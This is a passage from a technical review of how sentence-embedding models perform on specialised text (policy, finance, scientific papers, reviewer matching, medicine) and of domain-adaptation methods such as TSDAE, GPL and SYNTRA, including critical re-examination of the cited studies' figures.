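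Where the best model erred, it grouped statements by shared words and broad topic, whereas the experts grouped them by the kind of problem they describe. For the experts, a complaint about complicated central regulation belonged with one about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law, because both concern rules that constrain Danish municipalities. The model placed the complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. It also put deliberate manipulation with AI, historical bias in AI systems and the difficulty of checking AI-generated content close together, although the experts saw them as having different causes that call for different policies. No tokeniser could prevent these errors, because the words are familiar and the model lacks the experts' knowledge of how the issues are connected.

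Shared wording doesn't explain the experts' arrangements either. Rystrøm and colleagues tested two methods that compare only spelling, one using whole words and the other short strings of letters, and report that both did worse than most embedding models. Their detailed results on sorting the statements into groups support this for the whole-word method, which was close to chance. But the letter-string method did better than all but three of the 32 models on the Danish statements, though much worse on the English ones. Danish joins words into long compounds, so shared letter strings may reveal related words that a whole-word comparison misses.

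The panels were small and their members had similar backgrounds. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers left out some of the experts, so it is fairly reliable for these panels, but that doesn't make it reliable for other groups of experts. The study also has no everyday text for comparison. People who arranged statements about cooking or football might disagree with the models just as often, so the gap between the models and these experts doesn't show how much worse the models do on policy than on ordinary subjects.

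### Comparing the fields

These losses aren't directly comparable. Removing the technical term lowers embedding models' search scores on aerospace reports by 13% to 39%, while moving from the general to the financial benchmark lowers the average score by 1% to 12%. The financial loss is smaller partly because the average includes many tasks in which the terms matter little or appear in both texts. In any field, the loss is likely to be nearer the lower end when users know the exact terminology, and larger when they describe things in their own words.

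General leaderboards give limited guidance on which model to choose. Tang and Yang conclude that rankings on MTEB and FinMTEB are unrelated because none of their seven correlations, one for each kind of task, is statistically significant. But the published significance values fit a comparison of five models, not seven, and with five models only an almost perfect correlation would be significant. The overall averages of their seven models have a rank correlation of 0.75, which also falls just short of significance. The policy study is more informative because it covers 32 models. Its correlation with the Danish part of the general benchmark was 0.62, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the model that came first with the experts was only 14th on the general benchmark, so a team that tested just the top ten would have missed it.

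That model was paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet, from the SBERT library. Rystrøm and colleagues note that several models of this kind, trained on similarity instead of search, did better than their general rank suggested, while OpenAI's newer models did worse. This fits the difference between similarity and relevance, since many points on a general leaderboard come from search tasks, and a model tuned to match questions with answers has no particular advantage in grouping statements.

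For the SBERT family as a whole, the results in specialised fields are few and mixed:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet | Policy statements, agreement with experts | First of 32 models, but well short of the experts |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | FinMTEB, average of all tasks | 54.31, last of seven models |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Changes in annual reports, AUC | 0.626, level with OpenAI's ada-002 |
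| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Changes in annual reports, AUC | 0.599 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on inference data | Pairs of patent phrases, Spearman correlation | 0.577 |

Only the model in the last row is of the original kind. Its score of 0.577 is about 0.2 lower than SBERT-NLI-base's score on the STS Benchmark, but short phrases are difficult for sentence models in any field, so technical vocabulary can't be the only cause of the gap.

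The aerospace test best isolates the effect of the term, but it includes no SBERT-family model. Its four smaller models are, like SBERT models, encoders with contrastive training, and all-mpnet-base-v2 is smaller than any of them. It would probably lose at least as much when the term is missing, but nobody has run it on those queries.

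## Can the scores tell academic papers and ideas apart?

Similarity scores can be too high for two papers that use the same technical terms to study different questions, and too low for two papers that describe the same method in different terms. These errors matter when institutions use the scores to choose peer reviewers, remove duplicate ideas or look for copied work.

Testing the scores requires a way to group related papers without relying on their wording. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) uses citations for this. Researchers cite the work they build on, so papers that share many references probably belong to the same line of research.

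### Grouping papers by what they cite

Yoo started with 4 million papers from 2010 or later, half a million from each of eight scientific fields. Direct citations alone linked too few of them. A paper cites 40 to 50 others on average, but most of those were outside the sample, and about 17% of the papers had no link at all. Yoo therefore linked two papers if any of these conditions held:

- One cites the other.
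- They share at least three references.
- At least three other papers cite both.

For shared references, the strength of the link is

$$w(a,b)=\frac{|R(a)\cap R(b)|}{\sqrt{|R(a)|\,|R(b)|}}$$

where *R*(*a*) is the set of works that paper *a* cites. This is the bag-of-words cosine with references in place of words. Two papers with 40 references each, 10 of them shared, get a link of 0.25, while a direct citation counts for at least 1. After Yoo removed duplicates and papers without links, 3.58 million papers and 153 million links remained.

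An algorithm called Leiden then divided this network into groups. It looks for the division with the highest value of

$$\sum_C\left(e_C-\gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right)$$

Here *e* is the total strength of the links inside group *C*, *n* is the number of papers in it, and γ sets how dense a group has to be. Merging two groups raises the total only if the links between them add up to more than γ times the product of their sizes. For two groups of 20 papers, this threshold is 0.04 if γ is 0.0001 and 4 if γ is 0.01. Yoo used a γ of 0.0001 to find 73,477 sub-fields. Applying a γ of 0.01 inside each sub-field of at least 200 papers produced 328,738 groups in all, which Yoo calls research agendas. Agendas with more than one paper contain 19 on average.

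### The right topic but a different question

Yoo took 200,000 papers from each field, embedded their titles and abstracts with four models, and looked up each paper's nearest neighbours within its field. The table shows how often the top ten neighbours shared the paper's group, averaged over the eight fields.

| Model | Same sub-field (%) | Same agenda (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 52.4 | 21.0 |
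| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 51.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 47.3 | 17.8 |
| SPECTER2 | 44.7 | 15.2 |

One of the papers is about ultraviolet light from ionised carbon in Herbig Ae/Be stars, a type of young star. Its ten nearest neighbours under Qwen3-Embedding-8B are all about Herbig Ae/Be stars and belong to its sub-field, but only one shares its research agenda. The other nine study the stars with X-rays, near-infrared light, linked telescopes or models of their overall spectrum, and build on different literature. All ten would be useful to an astronomer who wants to read about Herbig Ae/Be stars, but nine would be of little use for finding out whether anybody has already made the same ultraviolet measurement.

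A paper's neighbours shared its research agenda more often when its terms were almost enough to identify that agenda. For example, one paper applied failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, to "smart product-service systems", and eight of its ten neighbours shared its agenda.

### How many right answers were there?

Yoo concludes that eight of every ten retrieved papers are off-agenda. But even a perfect model could not have reached 100%, because many papers had fewer than ten others from their agenda to find. The 200,000 papers per field are less than half of those in the network. A paper from an agenda of ten would have had only about four others left to find, and some of those may have been in another field's collection. Yoo does not report the highest possible score, so 21% may be a much larger share of it than it seems.

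The percentages are also ambiguous. Yoo describes them as the share of matches among the top ten neighbours, but the formula covers only the paper at rank ten. Closer neighbours match more often, so if Yoo used the formula as written, the average over the top ten is higher than 15% to 21%.

The result for the single nearest neighbour is stronger evidence, because a perfect model needs only one other paper from the same agenda to succeed. This neighbour shared the sub-field in 61% to 68% of cases but the agenda in only 36% to 44%, depending on the model. All the models still did far better than chance. Two random papers from the same field share an agenda at most 0.046% of the time, and the top-ten figures are 490 to 2,017 times the chance rates.

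Citation groups are only a proxy for research agendas. Each paper gets exactly one group, even if it contributes to two lines of work, and Yoo acknowledges that this slightly overstates the models' errors. Two communities that study the same problem without reading each other's papers would also land in different groups, so an embedding model that correctly rated their papers as similar would score lower. Yoo read the neighbours of 16 papers and found that the groups matched what researchers would call an agenda, but this is a small check for over 300,000 groups.

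### Why biomedicine and chemistry do worst

The results differ widely between fields. The table averages the results of the four models and also shows how many papers in the collection share an average paper's agenda, counting the paper itself. This number is the chance rate multiplied by 200,000.

| Field | Same sub-field (%) | Same agenda (%) | Papers available per agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 63.9 | 28.5 | 92 |
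| Computer science | 55.8 | 25.9 | 56 |
| Environment and earth | 56.0 | 21.9 | 47 |
| Materials | 52.6 | 18.5 | 36 |
| Engineering | 50.3 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Biology | 43.3 | 15.9 | 23 |
| Chemistry | 41.7 | 12.4 | 22 |
| Biomedicine | 29.3 | 10.2 | 18 |

Yoo's first explanation is vocabulary. Physics papers name distinctive instruments that tie them to a research community, whereas biomedicine and chemistry papers reuse general words such as "inhibitor", "receptor" and "pathway" for quite different mechanisms. A model could therefore rate papers on two different drugs as almost identical.

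An analysis in the paper's appendix contradicts the idea that distinctive words were what helped the models. Within each sub-field, Yoo measured the share of words that occur in only one agenda, giving more weight to rarer words. If distinctive words helped, this share should be lowest in the fields with the worst results, such as biomedicine. Instead, biomedicine has the highest share (22.2%), followed by chemistry (14.8%) and biology (10.8%), while computer science (6.5%) and physics (5.7%) have the lowest.

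Yoo therefore suggests that the models handle combinations of familiar concepts better than specific names. They can distinguish a "transformer for vision" from a "transformer for language" more easily than the cancer drug doxorubicin from paclitaxel, another cancer drug. The text includes the terms that would separate two biomedical agendas, but these terms are rarer in the models' training data than the names of computer science and physics topics. This fits the evidence that models represent rare terms poorly. Yoo cautions that the explanation was developed after the results were known and is based on only eight fields.

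The last column of the table suggests a simpler cause, which is that fields with larger agendas offer more right answers. Ranking the fields by agenda size gives nearly the same order as ranking them by result (a Spearman correlation of 0.93). Relative to chance, Gemini does better in biomedicine, where its 11.5% is about 1,300 times the chance rate, than in physics, where its 32.2% is about 700 times. Group size may also distort the vocabulary analysis, since a small sub-field contains more words that occur in just one paper and therefore in just one agenda. Comparing agendas of equal size would show how much of the difference between fields is due to language.

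### A model trained on citations came last

SPECTER2, the successor to SPECTER, is an embedding model for scientific papers. It starts from SciBERT, the version of BERT trained on scientific text, and its contrastive training treats papers that cite each other as matching pairs. Although the test is also based on citations, SPECTER2 came last at both levels in every field, except on computer science sub-fields, where it narrowly beat Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

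Yoo's explanation is that a single citation usually indicates a shared topic. A paper cites background, methods and rival approaches, and only a few of its references belong to its own research agenda. Many overlapping references reveal that agenda, but training on one pair at a time does not capture the overlap.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citation training. SPECTER2 is older than the other models and much smaller, at about the size of BERT. Yoo also ran its base version without its adapters, which are add-on modules for particular kinds of task. We therefore can't infer much from its last place about how well the same citation training would work in a larger model.

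### Searching for an agenda

Yoo also tested searches that start from a short description, such as "Axion Dark Matter Detection". The language model Claude Opus 4.7 proposed agendas based on highly cited papers, and Yoo kept the ten in each field that matched the most papers in a keyword search. A search succeeds if its first result shares an agenda with at least one of a few representative papers.

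| Method | First result from the right agenda (%) |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 39.6 |
| SPECTER2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 44.9 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 50.6 |
| Keyword queries written by a language model, re-ranked by citations | 57.7 |
| BM25, re-ranked by citations | 59.6 |

BM25 scored no higher than the weakest embedding models and 11 points lower than Gemini, so embeddings are not the only method that confuses neighbouring agendas.

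The re-ranking takes BM25's first 1,000 results and sorts them by how often the other results cite them. This raised the score by 20 points, which Yoo takes as a sign that citations contain information about agendas that the text-based scores miss. However, the test favours citation counts, because the same citation data define the right answers and the queries came from highly cited papers, which a ranking by citations puts near the top. The gain also varies by field. BM25 with re-ranking beat Gemini in biology (60.0% against 37.9%) but lost to it in physics (81.0% against 84.0%) and computer science (42.0% against 51.2%).

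The figures also don't match their description. With ten queries per field, the share of successful first results must be a multiple of 10%, but BM25's score in biology is 21.4%. The re-ranked BM25 scores are all whole percentages, as they would be if Yoo had averaged over the first ten results of ten queries. The order of the methods may still be right, but the test probably measured something other than the first result.

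### Matching papers with reviewers

Large conferences use similarity scores between each submission and each reviewer's past papers to assign reviewers. If a shared term makes the wrong person look like an expert, the submission may get an incompetent review.

Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, tested these scores against researchers' own judgement. They asked 58 computer scientists to recall papers they had read in the past year and collected 477 ratings of their expertise in reviewing them, from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (qualified in every aspect). The instructions encouraged participants to include tricky cases and gave an example: a researcher in information theory, the mathematical study of communication, may not be qualified to review a paper called "Theory of Information Dissemination in Social Networks", though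 it may look close to their work.

For each pair of papers that a participant rated, a method makes an error if it gives the higher score to the paper the participant knows less about. With ε for the ratings, the loss is

$$L=\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong pairs}}|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|}$$

so serious mistakes count for more. Suppose a participant rates three papers 5, 4 and 1. The differences are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. Swapping the first two papers costs 1/8, while swapping only the last two costs 3/8. A method that gives every paper the same score has a loss of 0.5, because ties count as half an error.

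The table also shows accuracy on easy pairs, in which the participant rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2, and on hard pairs, in which both ratings were at least 4 but differed.

| Method | Loss | Easy pairs right (%) | Hard pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, a general language model from 2018 | 0.34 | 70 | 57 |
| The matching model of a computational linguistics association | 0.30 | 78 | 62 |
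| TF-IDF | 0.28 | 80 | 62 |
| SPECTER | 0.27 | 85 | 57 |
| SPECTER+MFR, which gives each paper several vectors | 0.24 | 88 | 60 |
| TF-IDF on full papers | 0.24 | 84 | 64 |

TF-IDF is a word-count method that, like BM25, gives rare words more weight. All the methods except the last used only titles and abstracts. SPECTER was better than TF-IDF at telling familiar papers from unfamiliar ones, but not at choosing between two papers in the participant's own area. This resembles the gap between sub-fields and agendas in Yoo's audit. However, the error margins on the hard pairs are about ±7 points, which is too wide to rank the methods firmly. Because participants looked for tricky cases, the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary submissions.

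Word counts have a clearer advantage in a larger test from astronomy. Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*, used 435 proposals for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Each team had to name one member as a reviewer, nearly always its leader, which gave a pool of 379 people. Several methods compared each proposal's abstract with the abstracts of up to 25 recent papers by each reviewer. The reviewer a team had named should rank near the top for that team's proposal.

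| Method | Named reviewer in the top 25 (%) | Median rank | Agreement with reviewers' own ratings (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 79.5 | 4 | 0.832 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 71.0 | 7 | 0.827 |
| Keywords chosen by the researchers | 70.3 | 9 | 0.789 |
| SPECTER2 | 63.4 | 10 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5 | 24 | 0.811 |

Random guessing would put the right person in the top 25 7% of the time. Amado Olivo and colleagues attribute TF-IDF's lead to exact matches of terms such as "Type Ia", a kind of exploding star, and "brown dwarf". They argue that embeddings blur such distinctions.

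However, finding the person behind a proposal is easier than finding an expert, because people reuse their own phrases. The last column avoids this problem by using reviewers' ratings of their expertise on the ten proposals they had to assess, and there TF-IDF and all-distilroberta-v1 are practically tied. The set-up also put the embedding models at a disadvantage, because they averaged up to 25 papers into a single vector, which blurs the different topics of a varied career, while TF-IDF kept a count of every term. TF-IDF was at least as good as the embeddings in both tests, but it was clearly ahead only in the one that rewards reused phrases.

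*RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on Sentence-BERT. To build a new set of ratings, the team used a Sentence-BERT encoder to find papers whose similarity to a recent AI paper exceeded a threshold, then asked the people who wrote them how well they knew the recent paper's subject. Of the 1,055 ratings, 43% were at the top two of five levels, but 29% were at the bottom two, so in those cases the match was with someone who reported little expertise.

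The encoder does not cause all of these misses. A specialist in language models that look up documents may have helped with a single paper on graph learning without being an expert on graphs. A high score for that paper can put the person near the top for any submission about graphs. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that similarity to past papers is often not enough. *MERIT* (2026) adds that overall similarity does not show which kinds of expertise a submission needs.

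### Counting duplicate ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They embedded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. How original the model appeared depended on this threshold, which left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%. They concluded that generating more ideas mostly produces repetitions.

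They chose the threshold by inspecting pairs, and three of the pairs they published show what it separates:

| Idea | Nearest other idea | Cosine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing" | "Contextual Confidence Oscillation" | 0.70 | Different |
| "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" | "Quantum Superposition Prompting" | 0.77 | Different |
| "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" | "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" | 0.81 | Duplicate |

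The fractal ideas are nearly the same. Both break a question into smaller and smaller parts, ask the model how confident it is about each part and combine the answers. The quantum ideas are also close. Both have the model consider several answers at once and derive its uncertainty from how they are distributed, though in different ways. A threshold of 0.75 would have merged them. Si and colleagues did not report how the total of 200 changes with the threshold.

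The count of distinct ideas could be too low because all the ideas on a topic follow the same template and repeat terms such as "uncertainty" and "large language models", which raises the score between ideas that differ in substance. It could also be too high, since two descriptions of one idea in different terms can score below 0.8 and count as two.

False matches also accumulate, because each new idea has to differ from all earlier ones. Suppose two different ideas have a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.8. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a new idea falsely matches at least one of *n* earlier ideas would be

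$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

which is 63% after 1,000 ideas and 98% after 3,999. The 0.1% is invented, and real comparisons are not independent, but the formula shows that a tiny error rate per pair can make a stream of new ideas appear to dry up. The model does seem to repeat itself a great deal, as the fractal pair illustrates. To find out how much, one would need people to judge a sample of the supposed duplicates, particularly those just above 0.8.

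The model's default input limit of 256 tokens may also matter, because the published ideas are several hundred words long. With that limit, the score would depend mostly on the problem, the motivation and the start of the method, and ideas on the same topic are most alike in how they state the problem.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) later used the same model to compare the titles of human papers and machine-written proposals on 12 topics. The machine-written titles were closer together, with 0.76 times the spread of the human ones. But a simple classifier based only on which words each title contained could tell the two kinds apart with 94.2% accuracy, so some of the closeness may come from a uniform title style.

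### The same idea in new words

The main part of Gupta and Pruthi's study concerns the opposite error. They asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 machine-written research documents, most of them generated with Si and colleagues' code. The experts found that 18 of the documents either matched the method of existing work step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit. The researchers who did the earlier work confirmed this for 12 of the 50 documents (24%).

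One of these was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It uses the same technique as a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's confidence, but calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' own reviewers had given the proposal an average of 6 out of 10, just good enough for a major conference, and had not noticed the source. A person who knows both terms can see that they refer to the same table of connections, but an embedding model has little information about what an invented name like "resonance graph" means.

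The 24% figure depends on how the experts searched. Gupta and Pruthi told them to assume plagiarism, which may have made them too strict, and in four cases the original researchers lowered the score by at least two levels on the five-level scale. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. The documents came from 2024 language models, so the figure should not be applied to current ones.

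To test automatic detection, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. They then measured how often different tools recognised the copying:

| Tool | Detected (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o, searching an academic database | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching an academic database | 51.3 |
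| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3 |
| OpenScholar (36 proposals) | 0 |
| Turnitin (36 proposals) | 0 |

Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, looks for matching text, so rewording predictably defeats it. OpenScholar's result is more relevant here because the tool searches 237 million passage embeddings as well as using keywords. It also did poorly on the real cases the experts had found, listing the true source among its four or five suggestions only once. But the test covers the whole tool, including the language model that writes its answer, so it doesn't show how high the embedding search ranked the sources. With only 36 proposals, the true detection rate could also be as high as about 8%.

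Language models do much better when they are given the source than when they have to find it, which suggests that search is the main obstacle. With both texts in the prompt, a model usually identifies the copy. The 89% may overstate how well the models do, however, because all the test proposals were copies. A tool that called every proposal plagiarised would have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure how often these tools would wrongly flag original work.

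## Which remedies work, and how well?

On medical text, general-purpose models can beat models made for medicine. *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search* (Excoffier, Roehr et al., 2024) tested nineteen models on 100 entries from the list of diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing. ChatGPT reworded each entry's description ten times, and the models had to match the 1,000 rewordings to the right codes. The best general model, jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, was right 84.0% of the time, and the best clinical model, ClinicalBERT, 64.4%. This suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary is not the whole problem.

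But most of the clinical models had never learned to embed sentences. They had learned to fill in hidden words in medical text, as BERT does with general text, and nothing in that training makes the distance between two sentence vectors meaningful. Sorting the 19 models by sentence training separates them much better than sorting them by field:

| Models | Number | Average of exact matches (%) | Range (%) |
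|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to embed sentences | 6 | 79.5 | 74.6 to 84.0 |
| Medical language models | 9 | 48.9 | 38.2 to 64.4 |
| General language models | 4 | 42.1 | 31.5 to 52.1 |

The medical language models scored about 7 points higher than the general ones, so training on medical text may well help. Sentence-level training is associated with a larger difference, of more than 30 points.

Comparing PubMedBERT with S-PubMedBERT is close to a controlled comparison, because S-PubMedBERT is PubMedBERT after further training on web queries and matching passages. PubMedBERT matched 48.9% of the rewordings, and S-PubMedBERT matched 78.1%. Excoffier and colleagues count S-PubMedBERT as a general model because of this extra training, which exaggerates the advantage of general models over clinical ones. The extra training also added general text, so we can't tell from this pair how much of the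 gain came from learning to embed sentences. But general text alone is not enough, since plain BERT matched only 52.1%.

Many of the rewordings are easy because they keep most of the original words, such as "Shoulder and upper arm traumatic amputation" for "Traumatic amputation of shoulder and upper arm". "Pregnancy in the wrong place", meaning an ectopic pregnancy, is harder. None of the three leading general models or the three leading clinical models found the right code for it, or even the right group of codes. All six failed on 91 of the 1,000 rewordings. On another 87, the three general models were right and the three clinical ones were wrong. The opposite happened with only two rewordings. One was "heart collapse", a clumsy rewording of "heart failure", for which the general models chose the code for a collapsed lung.

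### Field text and matching pairs together

Another remedy is to combine medical text with contrastive training in one model. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues, 2025) trains GTE-Base, a general embedding model, on 2 million pairs of medical texts. The pairs include paper titles with the first sentence of the abstract, patients' main complaints with the history of their illness, and exam questions with explanations of the answers. Each training batch comes from a single source, so the model has to match a patient's complaint to the right history among those of other patients, rather than among exam questions that would be easy to rule out.

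The result, MedTE, came first on a new benchmark of 51 medical tasks by the same team:

| Model | Average of all tasks | Search (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.362 | 0.08 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.388 | 0.13 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.501 | 0.34 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.514 | 0.35 |
| GTE-Base | 0.529 | 0.41 |
| MedEmbed, an earlier medical embedding model | 0.539 | 0.39 |
| MedTE | 0.578 | 0.45 |

PubMedBERT again does badly without sentence training, but such training doesn't guarantee good results. Of the four medical models in the benchmark that have it, MedTE and MedEmbed beat GTE-Base on average, while SciNCL (0.509) and BioSimCSE (0.460) fall below it. MedTE, which was adapted from GTE-Base, scores 0.049 higher than that model. The gain depends on the kind of text. The average rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on hospital records and from 0.72 to 0.81 on descriptions of clinical trials, but fell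 from 0.90 to 0.87 on PubMed abstracts. GTE-Base was already good at abstracts and had more room to improve on hospital records.

MedTE's training data and the benchmark come largely from the same sources. Khodadad and colleagues removed the benchmark texts from the training data, but MedTE was still trained on thousands of notes in the same hospital's style. The gain would probably be smaller at another hospital.

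In finance, Tang and Yang had a language model write the training data for their adapted model, Fin-E5. They began with questions and answers that finance experts had checked. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct guessed who might use the text, for example a risk manager or a private investor. It then wrote a request that this person might make, and finally a document to go with the request. A small SBERT-family model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, picked out hard negatives. Only 100 training steps on this data turned e5-mistral-7b-instruct into Fin-E5:

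| Task in FinMTEB | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.645 | 0.757 |
| Pair classification | 0.739 | 0.801 |
| STS | 0.380 | 0.434 |
| Search | 0.675 | 0.711 |
| Re-ranking | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Clustering | 0.578 | 0.565 |
| Summarisation | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| Average | 0.648 | 0.677 |

More than half of the net gain from adaptation comes from classification. A team that wants to group or summarise reports would have been better off with the original model. The general commercial model voyage-3-large has the same average as the adapted model to three decimal places, so adaptation only brought an open model level with the best general one.

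### Rebuilding damaged sentences

Many fields have plenty of text but no matching pairs. Two methods from 2021 dealt with this, and SBERT's *Domain Adaptation* guide still cites both. The earlier one is TSDAE, which needs nothing but single sentences. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021), in *TSDAE*, train the model as follows:

1. Delete 60% of the tokens in a sentence at random. "The inlet valve on pump three leaks near the flange" might become "inlet pump leaks flange".
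2. Have the encoder turn the damaged sentence into one embedding.
3. Have a second network, the decoder, rebuild the original sentence from that embedding alone.
4. Adjust both networks to make the original tokens more probable, and throw the decoder away at the end.

With *x* for the original sentence of *l* tokens and *x̃* for the damaged one, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log P(x_t\mid\tilde{x})$$

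The decoder has no access to the token vectors, so the embedding must contain all the information it uses. For the decoder to rebuild "valve", the encoder has to learn that something with an inlet that leaks near a pump is probably a valve. The encoder learns such facts about the field from unlabelled text.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on technical forum questions, tweets and titles of scientific papers. The scores are average precision, a measure that rewards placing the right texts first, multiplied by 100:

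| Method | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.4 |
| SBERT, trained on inference data and STS ratings | 52.3 |
| The same general training, then TSDAE | 54.2 |
| TSDAE alone | 55.2 |
| TSDAE, then the same general training | 56.5 |
| SBERT, trained on labelled pairs from each dataset | 61.6 |

Training a model on text from the field first and on general similarity afterwards scores 2.3 points higher than the reverse order, perhaps because learning to rebuild sentences partly undoes the general training. About 10,000 sentences from the field were usually enough. Labelled pairs from the task itself added another 5 points, however, and TSDAE is weak on everyday similarity. A version trained on Wikipedia sentences scored 66.0 on the STS Benchmark, compared with 87.3 for the SBERT model.

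TSDAE also doesn't fix the models' over-reliance on nouns. Wang and colleagues removed words one at a time from matching pairs and noted which removal lowered the similarity score most. It was usually a noun, whatever the training method, even in models trained on labelled pairs. An adapted model can learn what an inlet valve is and still give little weight to whether the valve leaks or has stopped leaking.

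*Adapting Sentence Transformers for the Aviation Domain* (2023) used TSDAE as the first stage of training a model for aviation text. Researchers still use the method where training pairs are especially hard to get. For example, *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) applies it to Latin and ancient Greek.

### Letting a cross-encoder mark the answers

TSDAE learns from sentences and never sees a search. Generative Pseudo Labeling (GPL), which Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *GPL*, introduced, invents the searches. A small language model reads each passage in the collection and writes queries that it might answer. Existing search models then find other passages that look relevant to each query, which serve as hard negatives. Finally, a cross-encoder scores the query against both passages, and the embedding model learns to reproduce the gap between the two scores. With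 *s* for the embedding model's scores, *t* for the cross-encoder's, *d*⁺ for the source passage and *d*⁻ for the negative, the loss is

$$\Big[\big(s(q,d^+)-s(q,d^-)\big)-\big(t(q,d^+)-t(q,d^-)\big)\Big]^2$$

The gap matters because many supposed negatives are good answers. Suppose the cross-encoder scores the source passage 9.0 and the "negative" 8.6. Ordinary contrastive training would push the second passage away as if it were wrong. GPL instead trains the embedding model to match the cross-encoder's gap of 0.4. If the embedding model's gap is 3, the loss is (3 − 0.4)² = 6.76, and training brings the two passages' scores closer together.

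The GPL paper reports gains of up to 9.3 points of nDCG@10 on six specialised datasets, and another 1.4 on average when TSDAE comes first. Yuksel, Rau and Kamps (2025), in *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation*, improved the method by searching for new negatives every 30,000 steps with the partly adapted model, which finds more difficult ones. They call this R-GPL. The table gives nDCG@10 multiplied by 100 for the specialised tests in their collection and for the average of all 14:

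| Test | BM25 | Before adaptation | GPL | R-GPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers (TREC-COVID) | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| Medical questions (NFCorpus) | 34.3 | 27.6 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 25.4 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 69.1 | 57.1 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Citations (SciDocs) | 16.5 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 44.1 | 41.8 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

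The paper gives BM25's average as 41.1, but the 14 BM25 scores it reports average 44.1. By the corrected average, the embedding model was behind BM25 before adaptation and ahead of it afterwards. On three of the five specialised tests, even R-GPL only matches BM25 or falls just short of it.

*On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance* (2025) compared GPL with a similar method and found that adaptation probably works better when the queries these methods generate are varied and resemble the test texts.

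### Language models take over

Newer methods use a large language model for both of GPL's steps, writing the queries and judging the passages. *CustomIR* (2025), which adapts an embedding model to a known collection of documents, is one example. The most developed version is SYNTRA, which Lyu, Tang and colleagues presented in October 2026 in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*. It starts with an unlabelled collection and typically five examples of a query with a relevant document. From these, a language model infers what users of the collection want and what counts as relevant. It writes instructions for itself, tries them on a small sample, evaluates the results and rewrites the instructions, for up to three rounds by default. A cheaper model then follows the final instructions to produce the training data.

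The criticism step improves results substantially. On FiQA, the first queries were summaries of the documents rather than questions an investor would ask. Under the first marking instructions, a document explaining that paying extra on a mortgage would not let someone skip later payments was marked unhelpful to a person asking about this, because it did not support their plan. Without the revisions, the models for FiQA and NFCorpus did worse than one trained only on general web searches. The revisions raised their scores by 23.1% and 45.0%, enough for both to pass it.

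SYNTRA also drops GPL's assumption that a query must be answered by the passage it was generated from. The language model rates every candidate passage, including the source, from 0 to 3. On 150 query-passage pairs, its decisions on whether a passage was relevant matched the majority vote of seven human judges 91.3% of the time.

Training on SYNTRA's data helps weak models considerably, but the gains are often small for models that are already strong. Lyu and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on this data had an nDCG@10 32.4% higher on legal cases and 36.0% higher on scientific papers than the same model trained on web searches. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was already strong, gained 4.6% on the legal cases, 1.5% on a test called EvidenceBench and 1.1% on a search test for scientific papers. BGE-M3 gained 0.7%, 27.6% and 1.5% on the same three tests. For some tasks,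 the example pairs came from the test data. They were used only as demonstrations, not for training, but a new user would not have that advantage.

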